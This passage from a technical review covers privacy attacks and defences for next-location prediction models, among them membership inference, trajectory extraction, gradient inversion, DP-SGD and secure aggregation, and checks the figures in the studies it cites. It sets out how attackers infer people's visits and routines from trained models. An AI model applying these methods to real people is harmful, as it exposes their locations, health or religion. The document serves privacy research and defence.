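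Each stay also has a start time and a duration, and trying every combination took 82 hours for the 100 students. Atrey and colleagues cut this to 41 minutes by assuming that people carry their phones all the time, so that one stay begins when the previous one ends. They also ignored buildings to which the model gave a probability of less than 1%. With three guesses, the fast attack found the right building 77.6% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the slow one.

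A gradient descent search, similar to the one in gradient inversion, stayed below 16%. The researchers attribute this to the large number of places and to the lack of intermediate values, which also hinders ST-GIA on numbered cells.

An attacker who knew only the current place did about as well as one who also knew one of the two earlier stays. Using a rough estimate of pᵢ lowered the attack's accuracy by 5% to 10%, and omitting pᵢ lowered it further. It is hard to say how much the model itself reveals, because students spend most of their time in one building and an attacker could guess fairly well from pᵢ alone.

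The model does contribute, however. The attack was more accurate against students whose personal models predicted better, with a correlation of 0.80. When the researchers switched from 150 buildings to 2,956 wi-fi access points, the attack became less accurate, and this correlation almost disappeared.

### Altering the model's confidence

To protect the personal models, Atrey and colleagues designed a system called Pelican. It divides the model's scores by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

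pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A small T pushes the largest probability towards 1 and the others towards 0. For three places with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| T | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

The ranking of places stays the same, so top-k accuracy does not change. The attack compares the model's confidence in the current place across many possible earlier stays, and these differences mostly vanish when the confidence values are close to 0 or 1. The attacker then has little except pᵢ on which to base a single guess. In tests on the campus data, Pelican reduced the attack's accuracy by 46% to 54% for the two ways of adapting the model, and by 75% at best.

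The protection depends on the attacker not correcting for the temperature. For any two places,

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / T

In the example with T = 0.1, the logarithm for the first two places is 10, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives the original difference of 1. Pelican keeps T secret, but T is a single number, and an attacker could try different values until the probabilities look like those of an ordinary model. Rounding the probabilities would prevent this, but it would also turn many of them into zeros and lose the order that the service needs. A ranked list without probabilities would hide more, but the service would have no measure of confidence.

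In PMF, the provider cannot query a user's personal model, because the adaptor and the predictions stay on the phone. That protection would end if an app moved the personal model to a server or regularly uploaded the model's probabilities.

### How far the results apply to federated predictors

Cai and colleagues trained all their models centrally, as did Kouam and colleagues. No study described here attacked a finished federated next-location predictor, so the risk has to be estimated from how the models differ.

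The attacks by Cai and colleagues apply most directly to federated predictors that store a vector for each user in the shared model, such as the GRU network and Flashback that Ezequiel and colleagues tested. Any participant who receives such a model can enter another user's identifier. PMF's shared model has no user vectors, so an attacker cannot simply query it for a particular user's most visited place.

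The attacker could instead describe the person by places, for example by submitting a trajectory that starts at their home in the morning. PMF's Tokyo data had 2,293 users and 3,021 cells, or fewer than one user per cell on average. The model may have learned just one person's morning routine in a quiet residential cell, while its predictions in a busy cell would mix many people's habits.

The LSTM that Kouam and colleagues tested is close to PMF's network, because it takes only locations and times as input. They also ranked the training trajectories of other models on the Shenzhen data. A mean rank of 0 would put all of them at the top, and 0.5 would put them in the middle on average:

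| Model | User vector | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one day of input | No | 0.10 |
| LSTM, three days of input | No | 0.07 |
| DeepMove, attention over earlier records | No | 0.28 |
| DeepMove, averaged history | Yes | 0.22 |

The plain LSTM was more biased towards its training trajectories than either version of DeepMove was, including the version with a vector for each user. Removing user identifiers makes a model harder to query about a named person, but evidently does not prevent memorisation.

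Kouam and colleagues also checked whether memorised trajectories were easier to extract. In one test, the attacker knew the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trajectory and searched for the rest. In another, the attacker knew a person's home and searched for their workplace. Neither attack needs a user identifier. In the Shanghai data, the attacker generally needed fewer attempts for strongly memorised trajectories, and found the workplace more easily for people whose home and workplace the model had memorised as a pair. The link between memorisation and ease of extraction was weaker in some of the other data. The results do not show what share of people an attacker could expose.

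Federated training could weaken memorisation because averaging dilutes the effect of a place that only one phone has visited, such as the mountain hut. PMF's shorter training could weaken it too. The average Tokyo phone made about six passes over its records, compared with 200 for the models that Cai and colleagues attacked, and three of their four attacks grew stronger with longer training. However, PMF gives more weight to phones with high losses. These are likely to include the phones of people with unusual movements, whose records are the easiest to detect.

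Evidence from other tasks suggests that federated training does not remove the risk. *Res-MIA* (2026) tests whether a record was used to train a federated image-recognition model, using only queries and no shadow models, and it clearly outperformed earlier tests of this kind. Closer to movement data, *Physical Trajectory Inference Attack and Defense in Decentralized POI Recommendation* (2024) studies an attack on recommenders whose users keep their check-ins on their devices but share what their models have learned. This sharing happens during training, so the attack does not show what a finished model would reveal.

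A simple, direct test would be to train PMF's network on the same people twice, once on a server and once in federated rounds, and stop both runs at the same accuracy. Researchers could then compare how strongly each version favours its training trajectories.

Predictors that use a general language model, such as AgentMove, need a different test because the private data are in the prompt, not the training set. Kouam et al. therefore left such systems out of their audit. He et al. describe attacks meant to determine whether a person's information is in the prompt of a language-model recommender. If a company fine-tuned the language model on its users' trajectories, memorisation would become a concern again.

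### When a trained model counts as anonymous

A company that deletes its users' trajectories but keeps the model may still hold personal data under European law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. According to eucrim's *EDPB Opinion on AI Data Processing*, the Board published the opinion on 17 December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator.

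The European Data Protection Board concluded that models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", as quoted in Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*. Some may qualify as anonymous, and regulators have to judge each one individually. To qualify, a model must make it very unlikely that anyone could identify people in the training data from it, or obtain their personal data through queries. The assessment has to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

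By that standard, a model like LSTPM would be hard to call anonymous. With a user identifier, five guesses were enough to find the most visited place of 81% of the Foursquare users. PMF's shared model is a less clear case because it has no identifiers, but results from the similar LSTM suggest that it could still favour the trajectories of the people whose data trained it. Keeping the records on phones during training does not show what can be extracted from the model afterwards, so the company would have to test its own model. If the model is not anonymous, data-protection law still applies to it even after the records are gone.

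A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists profiling and special categories of data among the issues the opinion leaves out. Both matter for location data, because predicting where a particular person will go next is arguably profiling, and visits to a clinic or a mosque can reveal health or religion, which are special categories.

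## Training with noise and what it costs in accuracy

A company can test a finished model for memorisation, or it can add random noise during training so that no single person's data change the model much. How much the noise protects people and how much it reduces accuracy both depend on what the differential-privacy guarantee covers.

### One location, one record or one person

PMF's noise protects single locations. Other methods protect one training record, such as a check-in or a day's trajectory, or everything that one person contributed. The same ε promises very different things in these settings. The table takes ε = 1 and a person with 234 records, the Tokyo average in the PMF data:

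| What the guarantee covers | What the attacker tries to find out | Largest ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One location, with ε per kilometre | Whether a record came from the office or a shop 2 km away | 7.4 |
| One record | Whether a particular record was in the data | 2.7 |
| One record | Whether the person's 234 records were in the data | e²³⁴, a number with over 100 digits |
| One person | Whether the person's 234 records were in the data | 2.7 |

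The definition of differential privacy also limits membership inference directly. Let S be the set of outputs that make an attacker conclude that a record or person was in the data. Then

share of members detected ≤ exp(ε) · share of non-members wrongly flagged + δ

If an attacker wrongly flags 10% of non-members and δ is negligible, the attack can detect at most 27% of members at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. This bound is exp(ε) × 10%, so at ε = 5 it exceeds 100% and sets no limit. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do less well.

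The constant δ must also be small, because a procedure that published each person's data with probability δ would satisfy the definition however small ε was. *Differentially private learned models for location services* (Ahuja, 2022) therefore cites the advice to keep δ below 1/n for a dataset with n entries.

### Clipping, adding noise and counting the budget

The most common way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Abadi et al. introduced in 2016. Each training step works as follows:

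1. The procedure draws a random batch, in which every record has the same probability q of being included.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each record and clips it, which means shortening it to length C if it is longer.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the sum.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the model.
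5. It adds the step's privacy cost to a running total, and training stops when the total reaches the budget ε.

The formula for clipping is

ḡ = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. Even an unusual record can then change the sum by at most C, so noise of a fixed size can mask it. Clipping also reduces accuracy because it shrinks the largest gradients, which often come from the records the model predicts worst.

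For a single noisy release with ε no greater than 1, it is enough to set

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Training releases a result at every step, and each one adds to the privacy loss, ε. Summing these losses gives a valid but pessimistic total. For example, 400 steps at 0.1 each would come to ε = 40. Abadi et al. devised a tighter calculation, the moments accountant, in which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. It also accounts for the random choice of batches, because a step leaks nothing about a record it leaves out.

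Ahuja credits later work by McMahan et al. with extending the method to protect all of a person's records together in federated learning. Each phone trains on all its records, and the procedure clips the phone's entire update instead of the gradient for each record. The limit on a person's effect on the sum is therefore the same whether they have 30 records or 3,000.

### Noise on an average and noise on one phone

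Suppose 400 phones, PMF's default number per round, each send an update of 0.5 for some parameter. Let C = 1 and σ = 1, so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1:

| Who adds the noise | Noise in one phone's update | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| The server, once, to the sum | None | 1/400 = 0.0025 |
| Every phone, before uploading | 1 | 1/√400 = 0.05 |

If the server adds the noise, the average is 0.5 give or take 0.0025, an error of half a percent. If every phone adds its own noise, each update contains twice as much noise as signal. Much of that noise cancels in the average, but the remainder is still 20 times as large as when the server adds it.

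Adding noise at the server reduces accuracy less than adding it on the phones, but it protects people only from those who see the global model, such as other participants and outsiders who query it. The server's operator still receives every exact update. Protecting people from the operator requires either adding noise on the phones or hiding the individual updates.

Noise added by the server also matters less as a service grows. With 10,000 phones per round, the error in the average falls to 0.0001, so simulations with a few thousand users may overstate the loss of accuracy for a service with millions.

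PMF would need two changes before it could use this method. Its server picks phones in turn, but it would have to pick them at random for the privacy accounting to include the protection that random selection adds. Its weights also depend on each phone's loss, so one phone could dominate the average even if its update had been clipped. Equal weights would restore the limit on each person's influence.

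### Why rarely visited places suffer most

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter at every step, but a place's row in the location embedding table gets little useful signal unless the batch includes someone who has been there.

For an example, take C = 0.5 and σ = 2.5, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1.25. Training lasts 400 steps, and each person has a 6% chance of being in each one. Let every visitor who takes part add 0.05 to some number in the place's row:

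| Visitors to the place | Total signal | Typical total noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 × 0.06 × 2 × 0.05 = 2.4 | 1.25 × √400 = 25 |
| 200 | 400 × 0.06 × 200 × 0.05 = 240 | 1.25 × √400 = 25 |

The signal is about ten times the noise for the busy place but only about a tenth of the noise for the quiet one, so the model learns almost nothing about the quiet place.

Better engineering cannot entirely remove this loss of accuracy. A guarantee that hides whether any one person was in the data must also hide most of the effect of a place that only this person visited. Membership inference confirms such visits most easily, so the model can learn little from the records that most need protection.

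Bagdasaryan et al. (2019) found a similar pattern in image and text classifiers, where DP-SGD lowered accuracy most for under-represented groups. For example, a gender classifier trained with DP-SGD was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than when it was trained without noise. In a next-location predictor, accuracy would probably drop most for people who live in or travel to quiet areas.

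A smaller network needs less noise in total, so *In Search of Lost Utility* (2020) uses a simple predictor to produce private location data. The predictor's only inputs are the current place, the destination and the time, so its output doesn't depend on how the person reached the current place.

### DP-SGD and selective protection on check-ins

In *Where Have You Been?*, Cai and colleagues also tested defences against their four attacks. When they trained GETNext, their most accurate model, on the New York Foursquare data using DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 0.001, its top-10 accuracy fell from 71% to 4.97%. A random list of ten places would be right 0.2% of the time, but a list of the ten busiest places might do about as well as the model trained with DP-SGD.

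Cai and colleagues attribute the collapse to the more than 4,000 possible answers and to differences between users. Two people can follow the same sequence of places and then go somewhere different, so the model has to learn each person's habits from a few records, and noise easily obscures those habits.

The privacy guarantee was also weak for such a large loss of accuracy. δ was 0.001, slightly above 1/1,070, and the data covered 1,070 users with many records each. The paper's formula for σ applies to a single release with ε up to 1. For ε = 5 and δ = 0.001, it gives σ = 0.76. If the researchers used that value at every training step, the true ε for the whole run was higher than 5.

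They then tried selective differential privacy, which protects only the information that someone has marked as sensitive. Their method, JFT, has two phases:

1. It removes the sensitive information from the training data and trains the model normally.
2. It fine-tunes the model on the full data with DP-SGD.

Most of the learning takes place in the first phase, without noise. The researchers tested the method on nearly all the information that each attack targets, and on a random subset, such as 30% of it:

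| Attack | Protecting nearly everything | Protecting a subset |
|---|---|---|
| Most visited place | Success fell from 30% to 1%, and accuracy dropped by 10% | Effective, with a negligible loss of accuracy |
| Trajectory from a known start | Effective | Effective |
| Visit to a place | Detection fell below 20% at a 10% false-positive rate, with a large loss of accuracy | Accuracy still dropped by 20% |
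| Whole trajectory | Large loss of accuracy | Effective, with a small loss of accuracy |

Visits to places were the hardest to protect because nearly every record contains one. Removing them all leaves gaps in the trajectories, so the model learns moves that nobody made. Trajectory extraction was the easiest attack to stop. Even ordinary measures against overfitting, such as stopping training after 5 passes over the data instead of 200, worked well.

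The researchers also protected people's most visited places with geo-indistinguishability, replacing each with a place nearby. This too reduced the attack's success to about 1%, but the attack counted as a success only if it identified the exact place. The retrained model often predicted a place within 400 metres of the true location, so an attacker could probably still learn the neighbourhood.

Cai and colleagues describe the original place as indistinguishable from any other within 400 metres. Their ε values, 0.01 and 0.05, only make sense per metre. For two places 400 metres apart, the probability of a given noisy output can then differ by a factor of 55 at the stricter setting, 0.01, and by a factor of 485 million at 0.05.

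Selective protection also requires someone to decide in advance what is sensitive. A home address is an obvious choice, but a café can be just as revealing if the person meets a journalist there.

### A predictor that protects whole people

*Differentially-Private Next-Location Prediction with Neural Networks* (Ahuja, Ghinita and Shahabi, 2020) introduces Private Location Prediction (PLP), a predictor designed for person-level privacy. PLP uses a skip-gram model, originally developed to learn word embeddings from sentences. It treats places as words and learns similar embeddings for places that people visit close together in a sequence. To predict someone's next location, it averages the embeddings of their check-ins from the last few hours and ranks all places by their similarity to that average. Ahuja's thesis describes the method in full.

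This predictor is much simpler than DeepMove or PMF and has no parameters for individual users, but it still has about 512,000 parameters for 5,069 places. At the default settings, the noise vector added in one step has a length of about 890, while the sum of the clipped updates has a length of at most 33. Training can still succeed because the signal builds up over hundreds of steps, while much of the noise cancels.

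PLP uses two techniques to strengthen the signal. The first is negative sampling, which DeepMove also uses. Each example changes only the output rows of the correct place and 16 wrong ones, so the gradient has a smaller norm and clipping removes less of it. PLP draws the wrong places with equal probability, because choosing them by popularity would reveal information about the data.

The second technique puts several people's records in one bucket and computes a single clipped update from them. Mixing records gives the model more varied examples, but using fewer buckets makes the average noisier. Accuracy improved up to about five people per bucket and then levelled off.

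Ahuja used 739,828 check-ins by 4,602 people in Tokyo and tested the model on 100 people whose records were not in the training data. When trained without noise, the model included the correct place in its top ten predictions 29.5% of the time. With PLP, it did so up to 24% of the time at ε no greater than 4. PLP clearly outperformed ordinary DP-SGD and was 1.6 to 4.8 times as fast.

There seems to be a gap in the privacy proof, however. It assumes that one person can change the sum by at most C, because each person is in only one bucket. That is true if removing the person removes the whole bucket. If other people remain in it, their update can point in the opposite direction from the original one:

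| | Update from the bucket, C = 1 |
|---|---|
| With the person | 1 |
| Without the person | −1 |
| Difference | 2 |

The noise should therefore be twice as large; otherwise the true ε is higher than stated. Ordinary DP-SGD with one person per bucket does not have this problem, so part of PLP's advantage may come from weaker protection.

Even with that correction, PLP would probably keep far more of its accuracy than GETNext did. PLP kept 81% of its top-10 accuracy and GETNext only 7%. But PLP had less accuracy to lose, because it made predictions for users it had not trained on, while GETNext's 71% accuracy without noise depended partly on what it had learned about the users it was tested on.

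A shared model with a strict person-level guarantee can't include a vector that helps predict one user's movements, because the model would then depend strongly on whether that user's records were in the data. Ahuja leaves personalised models to future work.

PMF's personal adaptor could reduce this loss of accuracy. A shared network could learn general patterns with person-level noise, and each phone could then tune its own adaptor on exact records. The tuning would use none of the privacy budget because the adaptor stays on the phone. Neither Ahuja nor Feng and colleagues tested this combination.

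PLP would need changes to run on phones. It trains on pooled data, so the company has to be trustworthy, and its buckets combine several people's raw records. Phones that do not share raw records cannot form these buckets, so a federated version would lose one of PLP's two main improvements.

### Attempts to narrow the gap

*Private Next Location Prediction using Transformers* (2025) applies differential privacy to Transformers. A Transformer can learn more complex patterns than a skip-gram model, but its additional parameters also receive noise.

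Other researchers have studied artificial trajectories, which a company could share in place of real ones. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025) examines how much quality these trajectories lose under differential privacy. *The Long Road to Trajectory Privacy* also finds a significant loss with DP-SGD, and reduces it by giving the generator additional information under differential privacy. On the GeoLife data, this brought the distribution of generated points 41% to 61% closer to the real one than DP-SGD alone did. The improvement may not carry over to next-location prediction, because a realistic overall distribution does not guarantee good predictions for individuals.

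Public data could also help, because training on them doesn't use any of the privacy budget. In image recognition, Nasr et al. (2023) used 2,000 public images to raise accuracy at ε = 2 from 68.1% to 75.1%. Movement data are harder to reuse, since records from another city contain different places. FGLP's volunteers, who agree to share their records, could supply local data. FGLP's relative positions would also make it easier to transfer what a model learned in another city.

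### Spending the budget where attacks work best

Gradient inversion recovers locations most accurately in early rounds, so equal noise in every round may protect the early ones too little and the later ones too much. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, propose a defence that adapts to the risk:

1. It measures how accurate the attack is in round t and how many search steps it needs, and combines the two into a risk score γₜ.
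2. It gives the round a share of the remaining budget, and the share is smaller when the risk is higher.
3. Each phone replaces its locations with random ones from an area its owner has chosen, and trains on those.

If ε is the total budget, round t receives

εₜ = exp(−γₜ) · (ε − Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ₜ₎ εⱼ)

*A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces* (2013) had already proposed a way to manage a privacy budget along a trajectory. Its mechanism predicts each location from those already reported and saves budget by reporting the prediction, instead of a new noisy location, when the prediction is good enough.

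In the defence by Zheng and colleagues, the probability of replacing a true location x with c is proportional to

exp(−εₜ · d(x, c) / 2)

where d is the distance between them. Take a student who is in the dormitory and has chosen the campus as the permitted area. With εₜ = 2 per kilometre, the probabilities are:

| Reported place | Distance | exp(−d) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormitory | 0 km | 1.00 | 0.47 |
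| Library | 0.5 km | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Laboratory | 1 km | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Gym | 2 km | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Drawing the false locations from the student's campus keeps them plausible and close to the true one, which should help accuracy. But every report then reveals that the student is on campus, and choosing a smaller area would reveal the student's location more precisely.

The rule for sharing out the budget can also defeat its own purpose. Zheng and colleagues write that riskier rounds should receive more noise, and therefore less budget. But each round receives a share of what is left, and less is left each time. Suppose the total budget is 10 and the risk falls steadily:

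| Round | Risk γₜ | Share of remaining budget | Budget for the round | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 37% | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 61% | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 78% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Round 4 is the safest, yet it has the smallest budget and so the most noise. Once a round takes half or more of the remaining budget, no later round can receive more. Even an equal split over 50 rounds would require a first share of 1/50, which means a risk score of 3.9. The researchers do not specify how they convert their measurements into γₜ, so it is unclear how they divided the budget in their experiments.

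Measuring the risk means calculating the attack's accuracy, which requires the true locations. If the phones used their own records for this, the privacy budgets would depend on private data, and ε would not cover what the budgets reveal. Using public trajectories instead would avoid this problem.

### The published results disagree

Zheng and colleagues tested the defence in a conference paper and in the longer paper that introduced ST-GIA+. The conference paper reports how often the attack came within 500 metres of the true location. The longer paper reports the average distance between the true and the recovered locations, so a larger number means better protection. These are the results for the New York buses:

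| ε | Distance with DP-SGD | Distance with adaptive defence | Attack success with DP-SGD | Attack success with adaptive defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,960 | 1,586 | 6% | 9% |
| 5 | 1,916 | 1,064 | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 1,523 | 953 | 23% | 23% |
| 20 | 840 | 241 | 40% | 34% |
| 50 | 251 | 65 | 51% | 48% |

In the longer paper's table, the adaptive defence has a smaller attack distance than DP-SGD and two forms of geo-indistinguishability at every ε on all three datasets, although Zheng and colleagues write that its distance is larger in most cases. The smaller distance would be expected from noise that stays within a chosen area, because even an attacker who recovers the false location ends up fairly close to the true one.

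In the conference paper, Zheng and colleagues report that their own defence had the lowest attack success rate in six of the ten comparisons and tied with DP-SGD in a seventh. DP-SGD resisted the attack better in the other three, at ε = 1 and 5 on the bus data and at ε = 20 on Gowalla.

The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. If the average distance is 65 metres, at most 13% of the recovered locations can be 500 metres or more away, since 13% of 500 is already 65, so the attack should succeed at least 87% of the time, not 48%. The longer paper uses a stronger attack, ST-GIA+, which could explain part of the gap, but the same conflict appears for the original ST-GIA without any defence. In round 1 on Gowalla, an average distance of 22 metres implies a success rate of at least 95%, while the conference paper reports 56%. Either the distances are not in metres or the experiments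 differed in some unreported way.

Comparing defences at the same ε is misleading because ε limits the effect of clipped gradients in DP-SGD, but limits how well an attacker can distinguish two locations in the adaptive defence. Both papers also plot prediction accuracy against the attack's success rate, which is a fairer test. At equal success rates, predictions on the bus and Gowalla data were most accurate with the adaptive defence and usually least accurate with DP-SGD. Like PMF's risk score, the success rate does not account for near misses.

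## Hiding individual updates from the server

When the server adds the noise, its operator still receives every phone's exact update. Secure aggregation removes that access without adding noise. The phones disguise their updates so that only the sum is readable. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that Google designed for phones, which often lose their connection.

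### Masks that cancel

Every pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps round at some limit, as on a clock. Let the limit be 100, and let phones A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 1 for one parameter. The masks are 40 for A and B, 75 for A and C, and 22 for B and C:

| Phone | Update | With masks | Number sent |
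|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 + 40 + 75 = 118 | 18 |
| B | 5 | 5 − 40 + 22 = −13 | 87 |
| C | 1 | 1 − 75 − 22 = −96 | 4 |

The server adds 18, 87 and 4 to get 109, which wraps round to 9, the sum of the true updates 3, 5 and 1. A's 18 alone reveals nothing about A's update, because with random masks any update could have produced it. Real updates contain fractions, so the phones first convert them to whole numbers.

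Each parameter needs its own masks, and exchanging hundreds of thousands of them would be slow. Instead, each pair of phones agrees on a short secret and uses it to generate the same long list of random numbers.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 18 + 87 = 105, or 5, instead of A and B's true sum of 8, because C's masks of 75 and 22 have not cancelled. To prepare for this, every phone splits its secret key into shares and gives one to each of the others. A set number of shares is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing. The server collects shares of C's key from the remaining phones, calculates C's masks and removes them.

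This repair creates a new risk if C's message was merely late, because the server could remove the same masks from C's 4 and recover its private update of 1. Each phone therefore adds a second mask of its own and shares out the key to that mask as well. The other phones help the server remove C's pair masks if C has dropped out, or C's own mask if it hasn't, but never both. A dishonest server could try to remove both by telling some phones that C had dropped out and others that it had not. A stricter version of the protocol prevents this by having the phones sign the list of phones that haven't dropped out.

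With 1,024 phones and updates of about a million numbers, the protocol needed 1.73 times the traffic of unprotected uploads. PMF could use it and still weight models by loss. Each phone would multiply its parameters by its loss and send the loss as one extra number, and the server would divide the sum of the weighted parameters by the sum of the losses. But the server could no longer detect a phone that reports an absurdly high loss. FedGeo would need a larger change, because its server compares each client's model with the average.

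### Which attacks need a single update

Secure aggregation leaves the finished model unchanged apart from rounding, so it hinders only the attacks that rely on a single phone's update:

| Attack | Effect of secure aggregation |
|---|---|
| Comparing a phone's embedding table with the global one | The server sees only the combined changes of all phones in the round |
| Gradient inversion | The server has one gradient for everybody's records |
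| Testing which locations fit the LSTM's gradient | Too many locations fit |
| Comparing successive global models | None |
| Querying the finished model | None |

The test on the LSTM's gradient fails at 64 or more places, and three average Tokyo users, with 29 places each, could together reach that number. Gradient inversion also becomes much less informative. The attack by Bakopoulou and colleagues recovers an average location, which for 400 people would probably be somewhere in the middle of the city.

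These benefits require enough honest participants. An operator who controls 399 of the 400 phones can subtract their updates from the sum and obtain the remaining phone's update exactly. To stop a server from inventing phones, the stricter version by Bonawitz and colleagues requires every phone to have a registered identity.

### A place with one visitor

Even with honest participants, a sum can contain one person's contribution in the clear. Take the version of PMF with a separate projection layer, in which training changes a place's row only if a phone has looked it up. For one number in each row, the changes in thousandths might be:

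| Cell | Phone A | Phone B | Phone C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | +4 | −2 | +3 | +5 |
| Clinic | 0 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Cinema | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The server receives only the last column, which shows that somebody has been to the station and the clinic and that almost certainly nobody has been to the cinema. The clinic's sum equals B's change, but the column doesn't show that it came from B.

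Many places may be visited by only one client in a round. *Secure Federated Submodel Learning* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) studied shopping records from Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. In a round of 100 clients, 86.7% of the products in the clients' records appeared in only one client's records. The share would probably be lower for 500-metre cells, since many people pass through the same stations, but higher for individual shops and surgeries.

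The server also knows which phones took part in each round, so it can narrow down who the visitor is. Suppose it picks 400 of PMF's 2,293 Tokyo phones at random each time, and the clinic's row changes only when its one visitor takes part. Any other phone has a 17% chance of being in a given round. After three rounds in which the row changed, about 12 other phones would have been in all three. After six, which is how many models the average phone uploaded, the expected number is 0.06, so the visitor would usually be the only candidate left. Random selection strengthens differential privacy, but here it helps the attacker more than fixed groups would.

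PMF's default design makes a lone visitor harder to find, because every prediction changes every row slightly. For a typical cell, these changes add up to at most 0.08 times the effect of a visit when they come from one phone, but up to 31 times when they come from 400. The server would have to estimate their total very accurately to detect a single visit, and PMF's location noise would mislead it further.

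### Finding one person in location counts

Research on visitor counts shows how much a sum over many people can reveal about one of them. These studies attacked counts of people in each area and hour, not model updates. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, tested whether an attacker could tell if a target's movements were included in such counts:

1. The attacker chooses a target.
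2. An organiser assembles a random group of people, tosses a coin to decide whether the target is in it, and publishes the group's counts.
3. The attacker guesses whether the target was included, using a classifier trained on counts from groups with and without the target.

The researchers used about a month of records from London's public transport and San Francisco taxis. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attacker gives a higher score to a group with the target than to one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. An attacker who knew the movements of some users, including the target, reached an AUC of up to 0.83 for groups of 100. An attacker who knew the past counts of the same groups, and whether the target had been in them, reached up to 1.0 even for groups of 9,500.

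*A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that doesn't need other people's movement records, a requirement that companies could cite to dismiss the risk. The attacker estimates a few statistics from the published counts and uses them to generate artificial trajectories. The attacker then builds pairs of artificial groups that differ only in whether they include the target, and trains the classifier on those pairs. With counts from 1,000 people, the attack reached an AUC of 0.99 on both mobile-phone records and Twitter posts from Milan.

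Differentially private noise at ε = 1 barely helped when it protected one visit at a time, and the AUC stayed above 0.9. The noise is small compared with what one person adds to the counts. Someone with 200 recorded visits adds 1 to each of 200 counts, or 200 in total. The noise in each count has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of only about 20. An attacker who knows 20 of the visits still has a signal of 20 against noise of about 6. Other people's movements also vary, so the real task is harder than this calculation suggests. In the experiment, knowing a random 10% of the target's visits was enough for an AUC of 0.84 on the phone records. Guan and colleagues conclude that noise is effective only if it protects a person's whole trajectory, or at least a whole day of it.

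Pyrgelis and colleagues found that noise generally prevented the attack but made the counts less useful. An attacker who trained the classifier on similarly noisy counts removed up to 83% of the protection.

A sum of model updates is less direct evidence of where people were than a count, because it mixes the effects of place, time and prediction error and doesn't list how many people were in each place at a given hour. But the server receives a new sum every round. It also already knows who took part, so it would learn nothing by detecting that someone is in the sum. It would be more dangerous if the server could infer whether a known participant's data included a certain clinic, but neither study of counts tested that.

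### The cost of a large location table

Masking requires every phone to send every row of the table, including thousands that it hasn't changed. This is practical for PMF's 3,021 Tokyo cells. With the original 67,124 places, the table alone takes 17 megabytes before any overhead, while the 29 rows that an average user needs take about 7 kilobytes. In online shopping, Niu and colleagues estimate that a table for Taobao's two billion products would take 134 gigabytes.

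A phone could download and return only the rows it needs, but its request would reveal which places its owner has visited. Secure aggregation would not help, because a row returned by only one phone has no other updates to be combined with. Many federated recommenders add randomly chosen items as decoys. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty of choosing how many, since too few expose the user's preferences and too many reduce accuracy and increase traffic. Choosing new decoys every round also gives weak protection, because the real places are the ones that recur.

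Niu and colleagues, whose work appeared in its final form as *Billion-scale federated learning on mobile clients* (2020), limit the decoys to rows that somebody in the round needs:

1. Each phone makes a list with a random number for every row it needs and a zero for every other row.
2. The server adds up the lists with secure aggregation. A non-zero total means that at least one phone needs the row, but not which phone or how many.
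3. For each of these rows, the phone decides at random whether to request it, with a higher probability if it needs the row. It stores part of this random decision and reuses it in later rounds.
4. It trains on the requested rows that it needs, and returns zeros for the decoys. The server combines the results with secure aggregation.

The phones can choose the probabilities:

| Chance of requesting a needed row | Chance of requesting a decoy | ε for one round | ε for any number of rounds |
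|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | No limit | No limit |
| 88.3% | 11.7% | 2.02 | 2.71 |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Each ε applies to a single row, so for a phone that needs 29 rows, ε = 1.10 allows a ratio of about 70 trillion for the whole set. The middle settings also make phones skip some rows they need, which leaves gaps in their training data. In *Practical and Light-weight Secure Aggregation for Federated Submodel Learning*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2021) criticise existing schemes for losing information in this way or being too slow to be practical.

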